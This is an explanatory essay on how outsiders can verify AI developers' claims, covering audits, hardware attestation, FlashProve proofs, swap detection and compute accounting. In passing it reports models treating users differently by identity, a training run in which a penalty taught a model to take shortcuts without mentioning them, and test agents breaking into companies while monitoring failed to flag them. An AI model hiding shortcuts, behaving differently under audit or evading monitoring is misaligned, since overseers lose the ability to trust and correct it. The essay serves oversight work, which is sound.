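All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way for the auditor as for everyone else. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues), published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, examined whether this holds by presenting Claude models with 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known AI figures, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. The models then predicted their own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances on hard questions, graded answers and handled borderline requests.

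The differences were small on average but larger for some individuals. Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for her criticism of the AI industry, Claude was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious and 13 points less likely to give substantive help.

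Zhong and colleagues think it unlikely that any company trained for this deliberately. Their wider comparison supports this view, because 22 of 24 models from six families reported lower confidence when the user was Askell, and Anthropic could hardly have trained its competitors' models to react to its own employee. The effect still matters for audits, since a famous safety researcher who tests a model under her own name may not see what an ordinary customer sees. A tester who used only made-up names and companies would also miss behavior reserved for real and important people.

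Reading the model's reasoning would not have exposed the effect, because a judge found explicit mention of the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials in the main experiment. The user's identity came up in a large share of some older models' reasoning, but in less than 3% of the latest GPT and Claude models' reasoning, even though their behavior still shifted.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the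 solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while someone who counted only suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. This risk was behind METR's 2025 question to Anthropic about such penalties. Nobody can judge how much a model's reasoning reveals without knowing how the developer trained the model, and the public often can't read the reasoning. Zhong and colleagues could get only a summary of Claude Sonnet's.

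Models may also recognize an audit because it looks artificial. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied Petri with instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Their realism score, which measures how hard test transcripts are to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits had apparently not been badly wrong in this case. Developers hold most of those materials, so outside testers must use poorer imitations unless a company helps them.

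### How much a clean result supports

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has no hidden aim. An auditor who never reports a hidden aim when there is none examines the model and reports finding none. If the auditor would catch a hidden aim with probability p, the likelihood ratio of that report, in favor of the model having no hidden aim, is 1 / (1 − p).

| Chance of catching a hidden aim | Ratio for a clean result | Belief that the model has no hidden aim |
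|---|---|---|
| 0%, as with Lamerton and Roger's questions that did not use the name | 1.0 | 20% |
| 22%, the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench* | 1.3 | 24% |
| 58%, the best tool in *AuditBench* | 2.4 | 37% |
| 95%, an invented figure | 20 | 83% |

Even someone who trusts the auditor completely would be only modestly reassured by a clean result from today's tools. Dillingham and colleagues suggest that if developers routinely had outside audits, a company under political pressure to plant a loyalty in its model could credibly reply that auditors would find it, but auditors' current success rates would give an official reason to doubt that.

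A positive finding is much stronger than a negative one. If a specification rules out favoring the developer and a tester can reliably reproduce such favoritism, the developer's statement about the model's behavior is false, regardless of who the tester is or who pays them. The finding doesn't explain what caused the favoritism. A badly designed grader, biased web text, a disloyal employee or a deliberate decision by executives could each produce the same answers. Training records and internal messages might distinguish between these causes, but questioning the model further would not, because its training also shapes what it says about that training.

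When a model favors its developer, comparing it with other companies' models can sometimes narrow down the causes. If rival models favor that developer to the same degree, the bias probably comes from text that all of them learned from. If only the developer's own model does, deliberate training becomes more likely, though the developer might also have trained it on company marketing material without considering the effect.

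### Tests that anyone can repeat

Anyone with an account can test a model against a sentence from its developer's published specification. They can ask a question about the developer, swap in a rival's name, and repeat the question under several identities, including an ordinary one. These tests cost little and work well for finding open favoritism or a flat contradiction of the text. Dillingham and colleagues note that independent tests of commercial models also cover much of what governments use, because many officials use the same models as the public.

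People who can program have better tools. Anthropic released one of them, Petri, for free in October 2025, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to keep models from noticing that they are being tested. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and anyone can read the code and write new scenarios, so doubters don't have to rely only on tests a developer wrote. *AuditBench* comes with its models, training data and agent, so skeptics can measure how often a method finds a planted aim before they trust that method on a commercial product.

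Outsiders cannot search the training data or read the model's activations when a developer keeps both the data and the weights private. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware and skill can at least examine the activations.

If a tester publishes the prompts, dates, account settings and every answer, including the unremarkable ones, a hostile reader can rerun the test as long as the developer still serves the same model.

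## Proving which model is served and how its use is restricted

Outsiders ordinarily cannot tell whether a developer still serves the model that an auditor tested. A developer can save money by answering with a smaller model when its servers are busy, by rounding the weights to fewer digits, or by letting the model reason less before it answers. Song (2026) lists these and several other substitutions in *FlashProve-Next*, and considers them undetectable from the visible text alone when they affect only a small share of replies. Some have innocent causes, such as a busy server passing requests to one that runs a slightly different version. But after any undisclosed substitution, the product is no longer what the auditor tested, and a developer that wanted to deceive could give the auditor a well-behaved model and sell a different one.

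### Protected hardware and public logs

An ordinary server runs whatever its owner loads onto it. Some newer chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the owner of the machine should not be able to read or change. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program and data it is running. A user's device can check that statement before it sends a question:

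1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes what others need to recognize its signatures.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of everything it loads into the protected area, including the program that handles questions and the model's weights. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The user's device sends a random number. The chip signs the measurements together with that number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement, and adds an encryption key that exists only inside the protected area.
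4. The device checks the signature and looks for the measurements in a public log.
5. If it finds them, it encrypts the question with the key from the signed statement, so that only the measured program can read it.

The log in step 4 is a transparency log, a public list that its operator can only add to. The operator chains the entries with hashes, so anyone who kept an earlier copy would notice a changed or missing entry. Web browsers already use such logs to catch forged website certificates. For a skeptic, the main benefit is that the developer cannot quietly give one person a different model. The device refuses any program not on the list, so a special version for one customer would need its own public entry. This works only if people compare their copies, because a dishonest operator could otherwise show them different lists.

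Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, was an early system of this kind for ordinary consumers. When an iPhone cannot handle an AI request itself, it sends the request to an Apple server only after checking that the server runs software listed in a public log. Apple publishes that software for researchers to examine and offers up to $1 million for serious flaws. Apple does this to show that it cannot read or keep people's requests, but the same steps also identify what the server is running. In 2025 Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google launched one called Private AI Compute.

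A developer that keeps its weights secret can log only their hash, so somebody still has to test the model and record which hash they tested. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this inside protected hardware. The developer loads its model, the auditor loads the test questions, and neither sees what the other supplied. The hardware then signs the score together with the model's hash, and a user can later check that the model answering them has the same hash. The prototype ran standard tests on versions of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1.

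Attestation moves a doubter's trust from the developer to other parties. Anyone who obtained a chip maker's signing keys could sign statements for machines that do not exist. A flaw in the chip's built-in software might let an operator change a program after the chip had measured it. Physical security also matters because the machine is in a building owned by the developer or its cloud company. Researchers have found weaknesses in the protected areas of several makers' chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

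Somebody also has to read the measured program, because its signature would still be valid if it forwarded every question to another server that nobody had measured. The developer may have written the checking app on the user's device. Apple makes the chip, the server and the phone, so a person who distrusts Apple has to rely mostly on the outsiders who study its published software. AI developers usually buy their chips from someone else, but the largest supplier, Nvidia, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a determined skeptic may not accept it as neutral. Song adds that attestation schemes built on particular GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, do not carry over to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, so Google had to build its own version.

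Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose stronger hardware for rival states that trust neither each other nor the chip's owner. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that inspects everything going in and out. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the signing key. All parties could inspect the design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

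### FlashProve

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It lets one party convince another that it carried out a computation correctly, without revealing the secret inputs. Researchers proposed using such proofs on AI models some years ago. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), for instance, described how a developer could prove that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated test score. The main obstacle was the time needed to produce a proof, which *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, describes as historically many orders of magnitude longer than the time needed to run the model.

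On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a much faster prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way to catch a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who tampers with replies. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, then answers requests as usual and produces the proofs afterwards in batches. The user downloads the commitment once and one proof for each request they want to check, then runs a verification program on an ordinary processor.

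In a simplified version of these proofs, the provider repeats the computation behind a reply and records the intermediate results in a very large table of numbers. It then extends the table with an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a scratched disc still play. The code spreads every number across the longer table, so a table with even one wrong step differs from every valid table in a large share of its places. The provider commits to the longer table, and a fixed rule uses that commitment to pick the places it must reveal, so the provider cannot know them before committing. If a false table were wrong in half of its places, 40 random checks would miss every error about once in a trillion attempts. The provider also mixes random numbers into the table so that the revealed places disclose nothing about the weights.

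Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available Meta model, not on Claude (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*; Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the model | 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
| Machine | One Nvidia H100 GPU, 24 processor cores, about 290 GB of memory |
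| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed | About 110 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests; 17 for a single request |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Extra cost | About 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

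*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers had proved this model's work only once before, taking 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages about nine seconds for the same number when it works in batches. A single request takes about a minute and a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, so a user would normally read the answer well before the proof arrived.

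One proof covers one request with a context of at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words of question and answer together. Coding agents routinely work with hundreds of times as much text. The proof establishes that the committed weights produced those tokens, but not whether the weights are safe, how the developer trained them, or whether an auditor saw them. For an audit to apply to the product, the auditor has to record the commitment during testing and publish it.

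FlashProve also proves a slightly different calculation from the one a commercial service performs. AI chips round their results as they go, in ways that are hard to prove, so FlashProve works with a whole-number version of the model. Song argues that the two versions diverge on long texts and where two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest provider would then be unable to prove that it gave the answer it really gave. Song is promoting a competing system, but the objection matters a great deal when the public is suspicious, because if honest providers sometimes fail to produce a proof, a dishonest one can give the same excuse.

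Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Its team wrote machine-checked proofs of the system's main security properties in Lean, a formal language, partly because Claude had helped build the system and its choices can be hard to audit. But FlashProve exists in three versions: the one in the paper, the one in Lean and the code that runs. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that all three match, so someone has to compare them by hand. A skeptic who cannot do that must rely on someone who can, though because the code is public, that could be someone with no ties to Anthropic.

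Proving every reply would require 70 to 95 GPUs for each one that now serves users. A developer could instead prove one reply in a thousand, which would take 7% to 10% more computing power. This would still catch frequent cheating if someone else chose which replies to prove after the developer had sent them. If a developer answers 10% of requests with a cheaper model, a checker who picks 30 replies at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one that the developer cannot prove. Random checks are much worse at catching a swap aimed at a handful of people, who would have to demand proofs of the replies they received.

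*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, which proves a language model's work from end to end. Song's FlashProve-Next keeps the provider's normal arithmetic and proves only a random sample of the steps, allowing for rounding. It would also commit the provider to its hidden instructions and reasoning settings, which are separate from the weights. Song chose the default settings to catch wholesale substitutions, and under them a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering the share that can be skipped to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. In Song's tests, one proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and Maverick is more than 600 times larger.

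### Spotting a swap from the answers

Statistical tests, unlike attestation and zero-knowledge proofs, don't need the provider's cooperation. An outsider can send the provider a set of questions and compare the answers with those of the model the provider claims to use. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several such tests on providers that might be cheating.

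Asking a model its name is unreliable because the provider can secretly instruct it to claim another identity. Earlier researchers had trained programs to recognize a model by its style, with about 98% accuracy for unrelated models and about 80% for different sizes of model in the same series. When Cai and colleagues used such programs to distinguish models from compressed versions of themselves, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. They also tried a test that compares the whole distribution of answers, but it detected compression of the smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models but weakened when the provider used a substitute model for only some answers. A provider can also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

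Tests work better when the provider also discloses the probability the model assigned to each word, but many providers do not. In March 2025, OpenAI's programming interface gave these probabilities for the 20 most likely words at each step, while Anthropic's gave none.

A more recent test, *API-TAIL* (2026), does better without them. Honest companies run the same model in somewhat different ways, so the test adjusts for an overall difference in randomness, then counts the answers that still look improbable for the model in question. False alarms stayed within the set limit on all 26 honest services, and a few hundred requests were enough to detect a provider that swapped 10% of answers. The requests cost a few cents, and scoring the answers takes a few minutes of GPU time.

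To score the answers, the tester has to run the genuine model. That is easy for openly available models, but most outsiders can't do it when the developer keeps the weights secret, as with Claude or GPT. With only an ordinary account, they can notice that a model's answers have changed since last month, but not whether either version is the one an auditor approved. An auditor with access to the weights could buy answers through an ordinary account months after the audit and score them on the company's premises. The company would not have known, when it served those answers, which customer was the auditor.

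| Method | What a favorable result shows | Who can check | What a doubter still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The server runs a program and weights with known hashes | Anyone whose device can do the check | The chip maker, its keys, the building's security and whoever read the program |
| FlashProve | The committed weights produced this reply, in whole-number arithmetic | Anyone with an ordinary computer | The verification software, and whoever tested the committed weights |
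| *API-TAIL* | Over a few hundred requests, the answers fit the expected model | Anyone who can run that model | That the provider did not recognize the test requests |

### Limits on what customers may do

Knowing which model wrote a reply does not reveal why the customer asked for it. A request to find weaknesses in a company's network looks much the same whether it comes from the company's own security staff or an attacker. Developers therefore restrict use through published policies, contracts, technical safeguards and account closures. Outsiders can check some of these more fully than others.

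Usage policies and refusals are the easiest to check because the public can see both. Identity checks give the developer slightly more information than the request alone. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* reports that Anthropic has introduced them for certain consumer uses, partly to prevent abuse and enforce its rules. The checks help the company keep out people it has banned, but they do not show what a user intends to do.

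Attestation could do more for technical safeguards than for policies. If the measured program includes the classifiers that block dangerous requests, a user or regulator can confirm that they were in place on the server. Petrie and colleagues suggest going further by encrypting a model so that only chips running the required safeguards could decrypt it. The measured program could also include the list of customers exempt from the classifiers. The public would not learn the names, but an auditor could record the list's hash, which would change if anyone were added later.

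None of this would show that the classifiers work, which expert attackers have to test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government institutes attacked several versions of the company's classifiers before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes found weaknesses, which Anthropic then worked to fix. Those testers had privileged access, and the public learns of their findings mainly through the company's account, although independent researchers can attack the finished product.

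Developers also publish some enforcement figures, such as Anthropic's counts of banned accounts and appeals. These are hard to interpret because a doubling of bans in six months could reflect more abuse, better detection or a stricter rule. A doubter needs to know what share of violations the company catches. An auditor could estimate this by opening test accounts and breaking the rules in agreed ways without warning the enforcement staff. If the staff closed 45 of 60 such accounts (invented figures), the estimate would be 75%, give or take about 11 percentage points. The auditor could also review a random sample of banned accounts to estimate what share were banned by mistake.

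Contracts can be stricter than published policies, but outsiders rarely see them, and signing a contract does not ensure that it is followed. Several companies that run models for business customers promise "zero data retention", meaning that they keep no copy of what a customer sends. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) points out that customers have no evidence that the software carries out this policy. In November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported privacy failures at several providers, some involving requests marked for zero retention. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its list of those eligible for zero-retention requests. An attested program that anyone can read would suit this kind of promise well, because the promise concerns what the provider's software does. A promise about what a customer will do with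 the answers is much harder to check.

### Two contracts with the Pentagon

This problem is acute in military contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) from an appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contract still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and the department then ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

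The department said it had no interest in the prohibited uses, which were mass surveillance of Americans (which it called illegal) and weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

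The courts have since divided over the government's response. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026) and finding them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, but not to punish the company more widely for refusing its terms. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one, under a 2018 procurement law, that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk. *Appeals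 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic was weighing its options.

The litigation gave outsiders reliable evidence about the contract's terms and the dates of the demand and the refusal. The case concerned what the government could do to a supplier, so it did not settle how the military had used Claude. Anthropic could not settle that either, since Amodei had conceded that he did not know how the military used Claude in a deadly strike.

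Government lawyers argued in court filings that Anthropic's staff might sabotage the model or alter its behavior during the department's operations. Anthropic answered that it had no access that would allow this once the military was running Claude. A hash of the weights, which the department could recompute on its own machines, would have shown whether anyone had changed the model. It would not have shown the purpose of the requests, which was Anthropic's concern.

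OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the deadline that Anthropic had let pass. The agreement permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and certain high-stakes automated decisions. The company published only excerpts of the contract, in which the limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Critics objected that this added little to rules the department can change by itself. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. Within days the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman conceded that the company had rushed the announcement.

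OpenAI also says it provides its models to the department only through the cloud, keeps control of its own safeguards and has security-cleared employees involved. If so, it can check more than a developer that hands over its model. But those employees cannot tell the public what they see on a classified network. Someone who doubts OpenAI cannot confirm that the excerpts fairly represent the contract, that the safeguards are running or that officials respect the limits.

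An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could compare the full contract with records of what the department asked the model to do. They would still have to find out what officers did with the answers, because whether a human really decided on a strike or merely approved what the software proposed depends on what happens after the model replies. The department could make part of this easier to check by publishing the contract's unclassified terms in full, which would at least end the argument over what those terms are.

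### Models used inside the company

A developer's claims about safeguards usually describe the product it sells, while its own staff may use newer models under different rules. At a briefing in Washington on September 29, Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said of models inside the companies that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought this might have contributed to recent incidents, but did not name one.

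OpenAI acknowledged that it had deliberately left its safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said Claude was running without the monitoring and classifiers of the public versions when it hacked three companies during tests. Both statements were embarrassing, which makes them more credible than favorable ones would have been.

Developers, like auditors, have good reason to switch off safeguards when they measure what a model can do. But safety then depends on containing and monitoring the test, and OpenAI's own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. Chan also concluded that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which they use the model. Even a perfect proof that ChatGPT ran the advertised model and classifiers would not have covered the agents in OpenAI's test environment.

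A developer could extend attestation to its internal servers. It could encrypt the weights of its newest models so that only machines running the approved monitoring could use them, and log every exception made for testing. An auditor could then compare the log with the company's claim that it monitors all internal use. To rely on the result, the auditor would also need to know that no usable copy of the weights was running elsewhere, which requires an account of all the company's chips.

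## Checking claims about training runs and computing power

Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a reply came from a particular file of weights, but not how the developer produced that file. A developer might say that it trained a model only on the data it has declared, that the training took a certain amount of computing power, or that it trained no large models in December. These are all claims about what chips did in the past, so a verifier (whoever checks the claim) can look for evidence of that work.

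### Re-running parts of a training run

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Anyone who has the weights at one point, the program and the next examples can repeat the steps that follow, and should end up with nearly the same weights as the developer. A proof of training relies on this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes cryptographic commitments to its program and data. A random number that the developer cannot choose then fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.
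2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to continue from that point, and publishes its hash.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some of the segments between neighboring checkpoints at random.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoints, data and program for those segments, and the verifier compares them with the published hashes.
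5. The verifier re-runs each segment and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

Because the developer will not want to hand over its weights and data, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes small "trusted clusters" for the re-runs. The verifier would supply and guard the machines, and the developer would control what information leaves the building.

If a fraction f of the segments is false, k random checks will hit at least one of them with probability

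1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 2% of them. A verifier who repeats 150 segments chosen at random, or 1.5% of the training, has a 95% chance of finding a false one.

Shorter segments take less computing power to check but require more storage. For a model with 400 billion weights, a checkpoint with 12 bytes per weight takes up 4.8 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints take up 48,000 terabytes. At a 2024 price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive, the drives would cost about $2.2 million, which a leading developer could easily afford.

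Random checks are much worse at finding a small falsehood than a large one. The 250 malicious documents that can plant a backdoor would fit into a single segment. If a developer trained on them but left them out of its declared data, it would have falsified 0.01% of the record, and 150 checks would have about a 1.5% chance of catching it.

### How to fake a training record

Jia and colleagues introduced the method in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), partly to settle disputes over who had trained a model. A thief has the final weights but not the checkpoints that led to them, and the method relied on the assumption that inventing a convincing series of checkpoints would take at least as much computation as training. In 2023, Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a forger could do it with much less. They concluded that nobody could prove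 such a method secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

The same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud adapted the idea to checking what data a developer had used, and called the result proof-of-training-data. They made forgery harder in two ways. First, they required the training examples to be in random order, because a forger who works backwards from finished weights needs to choose the order carefully. Second, they used the fact that a model predicts examples it has just seen slightly better than examples it has not reached yet. A verifier can check with little computation whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the developer says came just before it.

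A developer could splice together the records of two different training runs. Only the segment at the join would be false, so re-running randomly chosen segments would probably miss it. A verifier therefore needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment and that look for signs of a join, such as an abrupt jump in the weights.

The developer could also cheat through the training program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes code that reads finished weights hidden in the data and copies them into the model. A re-run would reproduce the result exactly, because the verifier would be running the same code. One defense is to require a program with the standard structure of training, in which data can affect the weights only through the calculated corrections, and to run each part separately.

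Even an honest re-run of training rarely matches the original exactly. Chips add long lists of numbers in a varying order and round as they go, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh got exact matches across three types of Nvidia GPU by calculating at higher precision and recording how the first machine rounded borderline numbers. They did this with GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, thousands of times smaller than today's leading models.

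Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which graders score the model's own answers, is harder to check than ordinary training. The data does not exist until the model writes it, so nobody can commit to it or shuffle it in advance. A verifier would also have to check how the developer generated the data and re-run the graders. As of 2025, researchers had run only limited experiments even on the defenses for ordinary training. This matters because developers instill much of a model's character after pretraining, and a doubter probably cares more about that than about how the model learned language.

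Developers could still start preserving the evidence now. If they commit to their checkpoints, data and programs and store them, verifiers can re-examine them when the tools improve. A company that lied in 2026 would then risk being caught in 2029.

### Showing that nothing else was trained

A proof of training supports the claim that a certain model came from certain data. But even a perfect record of every declared run does not show that a developer has no secret model. To rule one out, a verifier must establish that the declared runs were reported accurately, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the developer has no other chips.

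Matching the work that a set of chips could have done against the work their owner has declared is called compute accounting. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and the developer uses 40% of that capacity:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10^26 operations

If the verifier can account for 95% of this work, the remaining 5% is about 5 × 10^24 operations, roughly 16 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. In two months, the unaccounted-for share would exceed 10^25 operations.

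The 40% is also uncertain, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a range for utilization from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the program and the kind of work. One approach is to count the hours that the chips were active and calculate how many the declared work needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

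The chips in the example were active for 72 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 40% utilization but the developer has secretly reached 50%, the declared work takes only 57.6 million of those hours. The developer can use the rest for about 2.6 × 10^25 hidden operations. If the verifier assumes 50% to prevent this, an honest developer that manages only 40% will seem to have left a fifth of its chip-hours unexplained.

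A developer could also pad the declared work, for example by declaring one experiment twice or submitting code full of calculations it never ran. The verifier therefore has to count the hours and also check the declared work for duplicates and useless code.

### Records, meters and receipts

Inspectors can count chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking the chips themselves rather than searching for secret data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips, while a developer could spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could follow a random sample of chips from the factory until their destruction. Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, whose invoices provide a separate record but do not show what the customer did with the chips.

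Electricity use is a better guide to activity. A few ordinary meters can measure the power used by a whole data center, though the reading includes cooling and other equipment. Measuring individual chips is more precise but could mean modifying thousands of servers. To estimate the number of operations, the verifier multiplies the energy used by the chips' efficiency, which varies with the type of work, the chips' speed and the temperature. The pattern of power use over time can also help distinguish training from answering customers, unless the developer disguises one as the other.

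A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, so a verifier can use the traffic to check whether they are doing the declared work. The most effective taps would sit between individual chips, but manufacturers would have to redesign proprietary hardware to fit them there. Taps farther away capture less of the traffic. If the developer encrypts the traffic, the verifier also needs the key.

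Inspectors could instead restrict traffic between chips by dividing them into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry answers to customers but not the much larger volume of data needed to train a big model across many groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the developer's code.

Chips could also issue receipts, which are signed records of which program they ran, on what data, and what weights it produced. Compute accounting requires a complete set of receipts, so the developer must not be able to run a job without producing one or delete it afterwards. Today's chips may not be secure enough for this. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive, since four million of Nvidia's H100s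 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The sealed enclosures proposed by Petrie and colleagues avoid some of this cost by putting a separate secure processor next to the AI chip.

The table gives the outlook in two reports on international agreements, one dated November 2024 and the other 2025.

| Method | Outlook in 2024 or 2025 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and filming chips | Possible immediately | Inspectors need access to every site |
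| Re-running declared work | Needs secure clusters that both sides trust | Forged records, reinforcement learning |
| Power meters and other sensors | Could be added to existing chips | No complete method for converting readings into operations |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors must guard the wiring |
| Network taps | Simpler ones could be added to existing chips | The best ones need redesigned hardware |
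| Secure processor beside each chip | One version could probably be ready for fitting to existing chips in under two years | Resistance to tampering |
| Receipts from the chip itself | A limited version exists | May require replacing existing chips |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that the vast majority of the verification methods it covered needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. These estimates are more than a year old and assume a government is trying to cheat, so they may be too pessimistic for a company that lets inspectors in.

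### Pledges to slow down

A pledge to delay a training run is fairly easy to restate as a claim about chips. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, inspectors could have slowed the links between groups of its chips for those six weeks. The company could have kept serving customers, and outsiders would have had good evidence that no large pretraining run took place on those machines. However, the slow links would also have prevented Anthropic from doing any other training that needed many groups of chips at once.

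A developer could also promise to keep each training run below a certain number of operations, such as the 10^26 that California's SB 53 uses to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that cast doubt on such a limit, even though it looks easy to check. Kaplan argues that because algorithms have progressed rapidly, the computing power used in training is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

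A run of that size is small compared with everything else a leading developer does. 10^26 operations cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and the 40% utilization in the earlier example. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a verifier could account for all but 5% of that spending, the rest would be enough for three such runs.

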